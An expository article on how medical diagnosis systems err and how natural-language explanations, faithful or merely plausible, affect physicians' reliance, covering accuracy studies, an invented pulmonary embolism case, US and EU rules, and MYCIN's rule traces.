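# Explaining the errors of medical diagnosis systems to physicians in natural language

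## Why a physician needs to understand a wrong answer

A diagnostic question-answering system takes a patient's findings and a question in words and returns a diagnosis or a list of diagnoses. The findings may be a typed summary, a whole emergency-room record or, in newer systems, an X-ray. The question may be as short as "What is the cause of his breathlessness?" Physicians call the returned list a differential diagnosis. It contains the conditions that could explain the findings, usually with the most likely first. Most current systems can also return a natural-language explanation, which states in ordinary sentences why the system gave its answer.

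Medical diagnosis systems now mostly use language models, programs that predict the next word of a text from patterns in an enormous body of earlier text. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, gives an example in an article that NDTV republished. In medical writing, the word "pneumonia" regularly follows fever and a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, so a model given those findings tends to produce that word. Some older diagnostic programs used rules that people had written, and a physician who doubted an answer could, at least in principle, look up the rule behind it. A language model has no such rule because it stores what it has learned in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones. Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but the same process generates this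 text, and it may not show what produced the answer.

### How often current systems are right

For more than 65 years researchers have tested diagnostic programs on difficult written cases. In April 2026 the journal *Science* published a large test of this sort on o1, a model from OpenAI that reasons in a chain of thought. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave a preview version of the model 143 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The right diagnosis stood somewhere in the model's list in 78.3% of cases and at the top of it in 52%. If very close or merely helpful diagnoses also count, the figure is 97.9%. So the "accuracy" of one model on one set of cases runs from about half to nearly all, depending on what the grader accepts. (The model might have met some of these cases in training. It did slightly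 worse on cases published after its training data ended, 73.5% against 79.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.)

The same team took the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston and asked o1 for a differential diagnosis at three points. It gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases at triage, 72.4% after the emergency physician had seen the patient and 81.6% on admission to a ward or intensive care. The two physicians it was compared with, both internists according to Fortune (2026), reached 55.3% and 50.0% at triage, and 78.9% and 69.7% on admission. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them, but they gave the same score only 54% of the time. The model and the physicians worked from text alone. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction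 to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the task was to write a second opinion, which is quite different from deciding in real time what to do with a patient.

Six months later Microsoft reported results for MAI-DxO, a program in which several language-model roles argue over a case, request findings and order tests. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, and 80% of a set of emergency cases, compared with 47%. The gap is partly due to which physicians were tested, since the specialists who usually handle such complex cases took no part, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. GPT-5 with a short prompt and no panel of roles reached 78.9% on the complex cases. These comparisons and the emergency-room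 test of o1 are vignette studies, in which clinicians judged written or pictured cases rather than patients in their care.

Accuracy is lower in harder tests. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), seven models had to gather the facts of 1,000 published cases through conversation, and the best was correct or partly correct in 54.4%. The 32 cases in *ClinEdge* (2026) come from real practice, and medical professionals chose each one because it had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching. The best of seven systems passed 8. Because these cases were chosen to make systems fail, the result does not show how often systems fail in ordinary practice. But even at the higher accuracy figures, a physician would get a wrong answer every few patients, without knowing in advance which patients.

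### One wrong answer with five possible causes

In this invented case, a man of 58 comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness. He has a dry cough, a temperature of 38.0 °C and a fast pulse, and his X-ray shows a small cloudy patch at the base of the right lung. His left calf is swollen, and he had a knee replacement three weeks ago. The physician enters his record and asks the system what is causing the breathlessness. It returns "pneumonia", an infection of the lung. In fact he has a pulmonary embolism. A clot formed in his leg, travelled to the lung and blocked an artery, and the cloudy patch is lung tissue that has lost its blood supply. Antibiotics will not treat the clot. He needs a CT scan of the lung arteries and a drug that prevents further clotting, and delay could kill him.

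Suppose that the surgeon works at another hospital, so that the operation never reached the record, and that nobody typed in the calf. A finding is then missing, and "pneumonia" is a fair reading of what the system received. The physician should ask the patient about recent operations, look at his legs, add what she finds and put the question again. The error will recur with every patient whose record has the same gap, and it will stop when somebody closes the gap; it gives her no reason to distrust the model's medicine. How much such gaps matter in general is visible in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), where 32 models worked through 20 complex cases of blood cancer and had to request information one item at a time. The share of the available information that a model obtained correlated with its overall accuracy at 0.69. (That is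 a correlation, and models that ask more may also be better at everything else.)

The system could also give a wrong answer with the operation and the calf in the record, because the answer depends on a false medical claim, that a clot in the lung never causes fever. Adding more findings will not fix this error. The physician needs to check the claim against a textbook or a guideline, reject the answer and go on to the scan. She should also be wary of the system's other answers about patients with fever, because the error will recur wherever the false claim matters, in her hospital and in every other that uses the model, until the developer corrects it.

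A system can also have all the relevant facts right and still weigh them badly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that among patients with fever and such a patch, pneumonia is twenty times as common as a clot, a recent operation is five times as common in clot patients as in pneumonia patients, and a swollen calf is eight times as common. If we treat the two findings as independent, the odds of a clot are 1/20 × 5 × 8 = 2, or two to one in its favour. A system that in effect counts the calf as a factor of two instead of eight gets 1/20 × 5 × 2 = 1/2, which favours pneumonia by two to one. Every sentence in its explanation could still be true. The physician should redo the weighing by setting the two diagnoses side by side, asking which findings each one leaves unexplained, and running a standard checklist for clots. It is hard to predict when the error will recur, because a slightly fainter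 patch might have tipped the balance the other way, but physicians should watch for it in patients with obvious signs of a common illness and subtle signs of a dangerous one. This weakness seems to be widespread. In the blood-cancer cases, the models averaged 66.6% on diagnosis but only 43.6% on weighing the alternatives, which was the weakest part for all 32 models.

The system may also answer "pneumonia" because it has misread the question. The physician asked for the most dangerous cause that she must exclude, and the system answered as if she had asked for the most likely one, for which "pneumonia" may be a decent answer. She should reword the question and ask it by itself. The wording caused the error, so the same phrase will cause it again with other patients, and changing the phrase will probably fix it. Wen, Elwazir and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting and evaluating a deep learning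 language model for clinical why-question answering*, give a real example from an early system. The question was why a patient was on a drip of Lasix, a drug that makes the body pass more urine. The system picked "diuresis", the drug's intended effect, but the reference answer was "decreased urine output", the problem that led to the drip.

The remaining cause is a learned shortcut, a cue that went along with a diagnosis in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. For example, a hospital might file every breathless winter patient under the heading "chest infection pathway", and in the model's training text, notes with such headings might nearly always have ended in a diagnosis of pneumonia. The model may then answer "pneumonia" because of the heading alone. The physician can delete the heading and ask again, several times, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the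 next. This is a crude form of what researchers call an ablation test, which removes part of the input or the model to see whether the answer changes. If it changes, she should give the original answer no weight as evidence and report the fault, because it will recur with every patient whose notes have that heading. The fault will also be hard to spot, because most of those patients really do have pneumonia. Wen and colleagues saw something like it when their system gave a side effect of the painkiller Celebrex as the reason for prescribing it, apparently because the drug and the side effect appeared in the same sentence.

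A physician who suspects a shortcut may not learn much by asking a second system from another company, because it may make the same mistake. In *ClinEdge*, a majority of the seven systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. The paper attributes this to shared training data, which is plausible, though a very tempting wrong option would produce the same pattern. *ClinEdge* compares the systems only with each other, so it does not show how many physicians would have chosen the same option.

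### What an accuracy figure leaves out

An accuracy figure is the share of cases a system gets right, so each of the five errors above lowers it by the same amount. Two systems can both be right in 80% of cases while one fails on incomplete records and the other fails on a heading, and the remedy for one would not help the other. A hospital that knew only the accuracy figure would not know whether to fix its records, complain to the vendor or teach its staff to ask better questions.

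The accuracy figure can also hide the fact that a program fails on every patient of one kind. If 90 of 100 breathless patients have pneumonia and 10 have blood clots, a program that always diagnoses pneumonia is right in 90% of cases but misses every clot.

A model can reach the right diagnosis through a poor process. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scores models on the diagnosis and on whether they asked the questions and carried out the steps that the case required. Claude Opus 5, the best of 31 models, diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but met the full standard in only 29.4%. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% correctly and met the full standard in 3.6%. Part of this gap may arise because a single omission is enough to fail the standard. Still, a model that diagnosed pneumonia without an examination would be counted as correct when the patient had pneumonia, but would harm a patient who had a clot instead.

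This matters because physicians treat individual patients. In the invented case, the physician must decide whether to send one man for a scan or to a ward with antibiotics. She signs the order and is responsible for what follows, apart from any legal duty to give him reasons. She also has evidence that the system lacks, because she can press his calf and hear how he breathes. To combine that evidence with the system's answer, she needs some idea of what the answer is based on. If the system already took his swollen calf into account, the swelling should change her judgment less than if the system had no information about it.

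### When the reference answer is at fault

We have known the right answer so far because the case is invented. In a real test, someone has to supply the reference answers, and these are sometimes wrong. Wen and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic demonstrated this in an early, careful study. They trained BERT, a language model from the generation before chatbots, to find the reason for a clinical decision in a patient's notes, such as why a stress test had been postponed (low blood pressure). It could also decline to answer. The best version matched the reference answer exactly on 70.7% of 13,545 test questions. The team then randomly selected 100 cases in which the system's answer shared no words with the reference, and a cardiologist reviewed them.

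In 14 of the 100 apparent errors, the question had no proper answer, either because it made no sense ("why did the patient have removal?") or because the notes did not support one. In 6, the cardiologist found the system's answer as good as the reference, such as "bacteremia" where the reference had "sepsis", and in 12 he preferred it. For example, when asked why a patient was taking the antibiotic Flagyl, the system had picked "aspiration pneumonia", while the reference had "elevated white count", which is a sign of infection and hardly a reason by itself. In 7, both the system's answer and the reference were wrong. So in 39 cases the question or the reference was at least partly at fault, or there was no real error. Much of this happened because a program had generated the questions from older annotations. The system gave a plainly wrong answer in only 18 cases. In the other 43 it wrongly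 declined to answer, though in 19 of those the right answer ranked just behind the decision to decline. One cardiologist made all the judgements, and he reviewed only misses, so he could not have caught any wrong answers that counted as right because the reference was faulty.

Newer tests have the same problem. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases used in the MAI-DxO evaluation and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. That 18% is nearly as large as the share of emergency cases that MAI-DxO got wrong, although the 71 may not be typical of the rest. So if the breathless man's old chart says "pneumonia" and the system answers "pulmonary embolism", the physician has reason to recheck the chart as well as the system's answer.

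### Faithful, plausible and correct explanations

Suppose the system explains its diagnosis: "Pneumonia, because he has a fever, a cough and a patch at the base of the right lung." This explanation raises three separate questions that people often treat as one.

Explanation correctness is how far the medical statements in an explanation are true of the patient and of medicine. It is high here because the man has all three findings and all three occur in pneumonia. The explanation is also plausible, meaning that it convinces its reader, as it would most physicians. It is faithful only if it names what produced the answer. If the heading "chest infection pathway" produced the answer, rather than the fever, cough and patch, the explanation is unfaithful. Readers cannot tell this from the text, so researchers have to test faithfulness by experimenting on the model. The same is true of other forms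 of explanation, such as a saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced a model.

An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. "Pneumonia, because a clot in the lung never causes fever" is incorrect, but it is faithful if the system actually based its answer on that claim. A chest physician will immediately find it implausible, while a tired junior doctor may not. For a reader who knows the medicine, this explanation is more useful than the first because it shows her the mistake. If the first explanation is unfaithful, it leads her to check a fever and a patch that are both real, which makes her more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

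A faithful and correct explanation also doesn't guarantee a right answer. The system may accurately report the facts it relied on and still be wrong about the clot because it weighed them badly. The physician then has to notice what the explanation omits, in this case the facts about the knee and the calf.

### Following right advice and refusing wrong advice

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when the physician accepts "pneumonia" and the man goes to the ward without a scan. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and it can hurt patients just as badly. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a real patient from the Boston study who had a pulmonary embolism, improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication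 was failing. Using the records, the model pointed to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it was right. A physician who dismissed that suggestion would have been under-relying on the model.

The goal is selective reliance, which means following right advice more often than wrong advice. Researchers measure it as the difference between the two rates. If a system is right for 80 of 100 patients, and a physician follows 72 of the 80 right answers (90%) and 6 of the 20 wrong ones (30%), her selective reliance is 60 percentage points. A colleague who follows every answer has a selective reliance of zero, because both rates are 100%.

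But the colleague still ends up with 80 right diagnoses. The selective physician has 72, plus however many she can diagnose herself among the 14 patients whose wrong advice she refused. She needs 8 of those 14 to match the colleague. With a system that is right for 95 patients in 100, the same habits would make her refuse nine or ten right answers and only three or four wrong ones. Even if she then diagnosed all of those three or four patients correctly, she would do worse than the colleague who never checks. So the better these systems become, the more explanations need to make physicians less suspicious of right answers as well as more suspicious of wrong ones.

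## The argument that reasons help, and the case against it

The usual argument for giving a physician the system's reasons has four premises:

1. The explanation reports the reasons that actually produced the answer.
2. The physician can check those reasons against the patient and against medical knowledge.
3. A flaw in the reasons is a sign that the answer is wrong.
4. The physician acts on what she finds, so she rejects the answer if the reasons are flawed and follows it if they are sound.

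If all four hold, she will reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, and her selective reliance will rise.

The argument that reasons help works best for one possible error in the breathless man's case, the false claim about clots and fever, provided the explanation includes that claim. It also works if the system overlooked his calf and the physician has looked at his legs, because she will see that the explanation doesn't mention the calf. It works badly if the system weighed true facts wrongly, and it fails if the heading on his notes caused the error, unless the explanation mentions the heading.

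People often argue, more loosely, that explanations build trust. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, and they think explanations, used appropriately, might foster it. But a physician who simply believes the system more will follow more of its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

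The bluntest criticism is that the explanation may not report the system's real reasons. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises a paper by Babic and colleagues, who call the supposed advantage of explainable AI "fool's gold". They criticise post hoc explanations, which a separate method constructs after a model has given its answer. They think these explanations reveal little about the model's logic and leave readers with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. A language model can explain itself without a separate method, but Atakishiyev and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the reasoning these models write out matches what produced their output.

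### Explanations for one patient

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations offer physicians a "false hope" in decisions about single patients. They accept that explanations can be useful in general, for instance to a developer who looks for patterns across thousands of cases, but they dispute the premise that a physician can check the reasons she is given. With only one patient to consider, they argue, she often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense, so she falls back on unsupported intuition. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies to this criticism and six others.

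A saliency map might highlight the base of the man's right lung. The physician sees the cloudy patch there and assumes that the model recognised an infection, but the map shows only which area the model was sensitive to, and something else there may have led to its answer. Cinà and colleagues agree that this is a difficulty with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Cinà and colleagues reply that health records are different, because a patient's body mass index or blood glucose has a clear meaning. A clinician who learns that these two values drove a prediction may be able to judge whether it is sensible.

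For explanations in words, this reply supports the premise that the physician can check the stated reasons, but not the premise that they are the real reasons behind the system's answer. She can take the man's temperature to confirm that he has a fever, but she still cannot tell whether the fever influenced the answer.

Sometimes physicians cannot even check the stated reasons. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, points out that physicians do not agree on the right answer to some questions, so they have nothing firm to check against. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. Cinà and colleagues respond to worries about misuse by comparing explanations to p-values, which researchers often misuse. They argue that the remedy is to train researchers rather than abandon statistical tests. This comparison assumes that training would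 also work for explanations, which experiments would need to show.

A better reply from those who favor explanations is that checking the system's reasons for single patients can expose faults that affect many. If several physicians report that the system keeps giving odd reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, the developer knows what to investigate. This is a good reason to show explanations, although they may do little for the patient being diagnosed at the time.

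### Accuracy before reasons

Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still give lithium to stabilize patients' moods without being sure why it helps. They accept both drugs because patients get better. Some ethicists conclude that accuracy should come first for diagnostic systems too, and that requiring explanations from all of them could harm patients if it led hospitals to buy less accurate ones.

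A convincing theory can also mislead physicians. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials then showed that patients did as well with smaller operations. A physician who had checked the reasons for the larger operation against the medical knowledge of the time would have found them sound. If medical knowledge is often this incomplete, it is a poor standard for checking reasons, and whether a reason seems sound is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

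Cinà and colleagues call this a false choice, because developers should test every system thoroughly whether or not it gives reasons. They also think an X-ray machine is a better comparison than a drug. Hospitals let only specialists operate one, because it can fail in ways the operator has to control. A readable model also doesn't have to be less accurate. They cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

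The drug comparison has another weakness. A physician who prescribes lithium usually has no better guide than the trials to whether it will help this patient, whereas one who reads the system's diagnosis of "pneumonia" can weigh her own examination of the man against the system's average accuracy.

An accurate prediction can still mislead. In a well-known case, a program for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was true in the hospital records because physicians had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept them alive. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true, and no test of accuracy on those records could have revealed the danger. Someone had to examine what the program had learned. But that person was a researcher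 studying a whole model, and Ghassemi and her co-authors also expect explanations to be useful for that purpose.

Other authors think the need for explanations depends on the circumstances. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the published arguments, reports that some think the need grows with the consequences of the decision. Others would accept an unexplained system where patients would otherwise have no access to an expert.

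### When an explanation makes the answer easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory of why explanations help in some tasks and fail in most. In their view an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify. Their main example is a maze. A system says that the maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either believe the system or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can trace it in seconds, and if the path runs through a wall she knows that she has to search on her own. (The check works in one direction only, because a bad path does not prove that no good one exists.)

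Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published studies and ask whether a person using a system that explains its answers did better than either the person or the system alone. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let the person verify the answer, and the pair did not beat the better of the two. In five, the explanation did let the person verify the answer, and the pair did beat the better of the two. In the remaining three, the pair also did, but so did people who saw only the system's answer and a confidence score. The theory fits all 29 comparisons. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had been published. Only one of the 29 tasks, choosing a treatment for sepsis, is medical.

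Their theory conflicts with the premise that flawed reasons signal a wrong answer. A system can give credible reasons for a wrong answer, as when it cites the man's real fever and cloudy patch in support of pneumonia. It can also correctly answer "pulmonary embolism" but give a reason that makes no medical sense. If the physician then rejects the answer, she loses a correct diagnosis. If she suspends judgment, she has to work up the case from the beginning and has saved no time.

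Fok and Weld also conclude that, in a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than how easily it lets the physician verify the answer. Suppose the system answers "pulmonary embolism" and points to the knee replacement and the swollen calf. The physician can confirm both and order the scan that will settle the matter, even if neither finding influenced the system's answer. On this argument, explanations can help without reporting the system's real reasons, provided the physician verifies the diagnosis itself and not just the sentences in the explanation. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over time, and a developer who wants to repair a fault certainly needs them.

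Diagnosis is usually harder to verify than a path through a maze, and Fok and Weld count medical applications among the tasks in which explanations mostly fail this test. In one of their variations on the maze, a person must decide which of three exits is nearest. They conjecture, but did not test, that a path to one exit would be little help, while the shortest paths to all three would let the person compare them. A differential diagnosis requires a similar comparison. The reasons for pneumonia show that it is possible, but the physician also needs to see how well a clot would explain the same findings.

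### How a persuasive explanation raises accuracy

The premise that the physician acts on what she finds can fail. An explanation may make her follow the system more often, whether it is right or wrong. This failure is especially misleading because the average result may still improve.

Let p be the system's accuracy. Let f1 be the rate at which the physician follows right advice and f0 the rate at which she follows wrong advice. When she does not follow the advice, she makes her own diagnosis, and q1 and q0 are her chances of being right when the advice was right and when it was wrong. (She can be right without following right advice if she sets it aside and reaches the same diagnosis by herself.) The share of patients who end up with the right diagnosis, or joint accuracy, is

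p[f1 + (1 − f1)q1] + (1 − p)(1 − f0)q0.

Take again the physician who follows 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice from a system that is right for 80 patients in 100, and let q1 and q0 both be 0.5. She follows 72 right answers, diagnoses 4 of the 8 patients whose right answers she refused, and diagnoses 7 of the 14 whose wrong answers she refused. That makes 83 right diagnoses. (The earlier count was stricter and gave her nothing for the 8.) Now compare two explanations that she might read:

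| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (f1) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows wrong advice (f0) | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Selective reliance | 60 points | 60 points | 90 points |
| Wrong answers followed, per 100 patients | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Joint accuracy | 83% | 86% | 86% |

The persuasive explanation raises both rates by 10 points. Accuracy rises by 3 points, but the physician gets no better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones, and two more patients receive the system's wrong diagnosis. The discriminating explanation makes her reject every wrong answer. The two explanations would score the same in a study that reported only joint accuracy.

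When q1 and q0 have the same value q, raising both f1 and f0 by d changes joint accuracy by d(p − q), which here is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 3 points. If the physician were right 90% of the time on her own, the same explanation would lower joint accuracy by 1 point. Persuasion therefore helps whenever the system is more accurate than the physician and does harm whenever it is less accurate, so studies have to report f1 and f0 separately. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, similarly recommends that studies keep the system's answers constant, vary only the explanation, and measure whether people detect errors and accept and reject advice appropriately.

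The physician's own skill matters too. Fok and Weld imagine two people using a system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can verify its answers perfectly, so they follow every right answer and no wrong one. With the system, one person's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and the other's from 50% to 55%. Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turned out, since it is sensible to defer to a nearly perfect adviser even when it turns out to be wrong. They would instead judge whether people follow the system when it is more likely to be right than they are. That seems a fairer way to judge a physician's individual decision, but f1 and f0 still measure an explanation's effect over many cases.

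The formula also allows a rough comparison between improving a system's accuracy and explaining its advice. With the same habits and no explanation, our physician would need a system that is right for 85 patients in 100 to reach 86% joint accuracy. An explanation that exposed every error would therefore help as much as a 5-point gain in system accuracy, and one that only halved the rate at which she follows wrong advice would help as much as a 2.5-point gain. These estimates treat all errors as equally bad, although missing a clot is usually worse than missing a mild pneumonia.

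### An experiment with medical students

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found roughly what the persuasive column of the table describes. The economists, from Peking University and Wuhan University, recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 written cases, which gave 3,855 decisions. For each case, the student divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right in about 73% of cases. About half the students, chosen at random, saw only the advice, and the rest also saw clinical reasons for it. Students earned more money the closer their points came to the correct diagnosis, under a rule that paid best for honest answers.

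The paper measures accuracy as the share of points on the right diagnosis. Explanations raised the students' accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong and they needed to resist it. The advice was right 73% of the time, so the average gain was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or 3.3 percentage points.

The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would leave a net gain of about 1.9, but the introduction reports a net gain of 3.2. Elsewhere, the main text gives a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 4.4. The direction of the effects is the same in all versions.

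Students who started with the right diagnosis put 79.9% of their points on it before they received wrong advice. Afterwards, that share fell to 35.7% among those who saw the advice alone and to 21.3% among those who also saw reasons. Most of the drop therefore came from the advice itself, and the reasons added about 14 points. Reasons helped when students started with a wrong diagnosis and received right advice. Those who saw reasons ended with 88.4% of their points on the right diagnosis, against 74.6% for those who did not.

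Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a student would have to think the system was to shift the points that far. Explanations raised this implied accuracy from 83.9% to 88.2% when the advice was right, and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. The similar increases suggest that reasons made the system's advice look more reliable whether the advice was right or wrong.

The participants were students, although the paper calls them physicians. They could not examine patients or order tests, so they could check the reasons only against a page of text and what they remembered from their courses. An experienced physician might find flaws that a student misses. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the system's confidence is above a threshold, and estimate that this would be 25–40% more valuable than always showing them. The threshold would help only if the system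 is usually less confident when it is wrong.

### What American and European law require

U.S. law already contains part of the argument for giving reasons. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, the last of which is that its developer intends health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but FDA regulates it as a device, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

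FDA (2026) issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January. The guidance does not bind developers, who may meet the criterion in other ways. FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it and what data they used. It also recommends that the output give relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected values.

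FDA explicitly bases part of its approach on automation bias, which it expects to be worse when decisions are urgent. It says that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks cannot meet the criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under a different criterion, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and the revision still leaves it unclear which decisions count as time-critical. A system that advises on a breathless man in an emergency department would probably be a device for this reason. If the system itself analysed his X-ray, it would be a device regardless, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

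Neither the statutory criterion nor FDA's recommendations for meeting it require a developer to show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons produced the answer. FDA comes closest when it observes that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. A developer could describe the training data and validation studies accurately while the system gave an unfaithful reason for diagnosing this man with pneumonia.

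The European Union's AI Act classes many medical devices as "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design the systems so that a person can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to override them. Article 13 requires information that helps to explain the output only where this is applicable, which is less than Khanna and colleagues suggest when they write that the Act requires explanations for high-risk systems.

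Article 86 gives the affected person, here the patient, a right to an explanation when a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems significantly affects him. He can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage but not diagnostic devices in general.

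An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date will apply to most diagnostic systems. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, so it appears to keep its original date of 2 August 2026. It may have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

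None of the three articles expressly requires an explanation to be faithful. A lawyer could argue that a physician cannot correctly interpret a system's answer if she has a false account of how the system produced it. But the articles set no test for faithfulness, so a hospital that wants evidence of it will have to ask the developer.

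## How a system comes to state its reasons in words

What a developer can tell a hospital depends on how the system produces its explanations. Some programs print a record of the steps they took. Others generate a sentence that resembles the explanations people have written for similar cases. The two may look alike when the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the record contains the step that went wrong, while the generated sentence may still look sound.

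### Printing the rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. It drew its conclusions from several hundred if-then rules that came from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned these rules into English. Rule 9, one of the shortest, has two conditions, which in slightly simplified code are SAME (GRAM, GRAMNEG) and SAME (MORPH, COCCUS), and one action, CONCLUDE (IDENTITY, NEISSERIA, 800). In the printed English version, if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a group that includes a common cause of meningitis.

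MYCIN's rules combined functions such as SAME and CONCLUDE from a library of 60, and each function had a sentence template with blanks. MYCIN filled the blanks from the rule, so nobody had to write out each rule in English by hand, and the English always matched the code.

The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that concluded something about the organism's identity, then for the facts those rules needed. It asked the physician for facts it could not work out. It kept a tree of every goal it pursued, every rule it tried, and why any rule failed. The physician could explore this tree with two commands, WHY and HOW.

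In one printed consultation, MYCIN prints a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN then prints its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, along with rule 37. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut. A second WHY moves one step up the reasoning tree, and MYCIN explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity. HOW moves down the tree. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites rule 27. When she asks the same about the gram stain, it prints "You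 said so" and the number of the question she answered.

A physician could also ask MYCIN about diagnoses it had not made. When she asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it gave the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and the condition that had failed, that the organism be round.

These explanations are faithful by construction, even when the answer is wrong, because each sentence translates a rule that the program tried and the tree records the result. If such a program diagnosed the breathless man and his operation were missing from the record, the physician could ask why it had rejected a clot, and it would print the rule that had failed for lack of recent surgery. If someone had written a rule that a clot never causes fever, the program would print that too. If it gave too little weight to the swollen calf, the weight would appear beside the rule, but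 the physician would have to know enough medicine to see that it was too low.

The trace still leaves out some things, such as why the system tried its rules in a particular order. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended only on when someone had entered them. A physician who asked why MYCIN considered one cause before another would therefore get no medical reason. Clancey's later program, NEOMYCIN, separately stored strategies for choosing the order, such as considering common causes before unusual ones.

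According to Clancey, the numbers often combined how strongly a finding suggested a cause with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing treatment. The trace might therefore print the correct number but misleadingly describe it as "strongly suggestive evidence" when it was high partly because missing the infection would be dangerous.

### Giving the reason behind a rule

A trace shows which rule the program used, but not why the rule is right. Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but had no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A physician needs that reason to judge when to break the rule, such as when an infection might kill the child.

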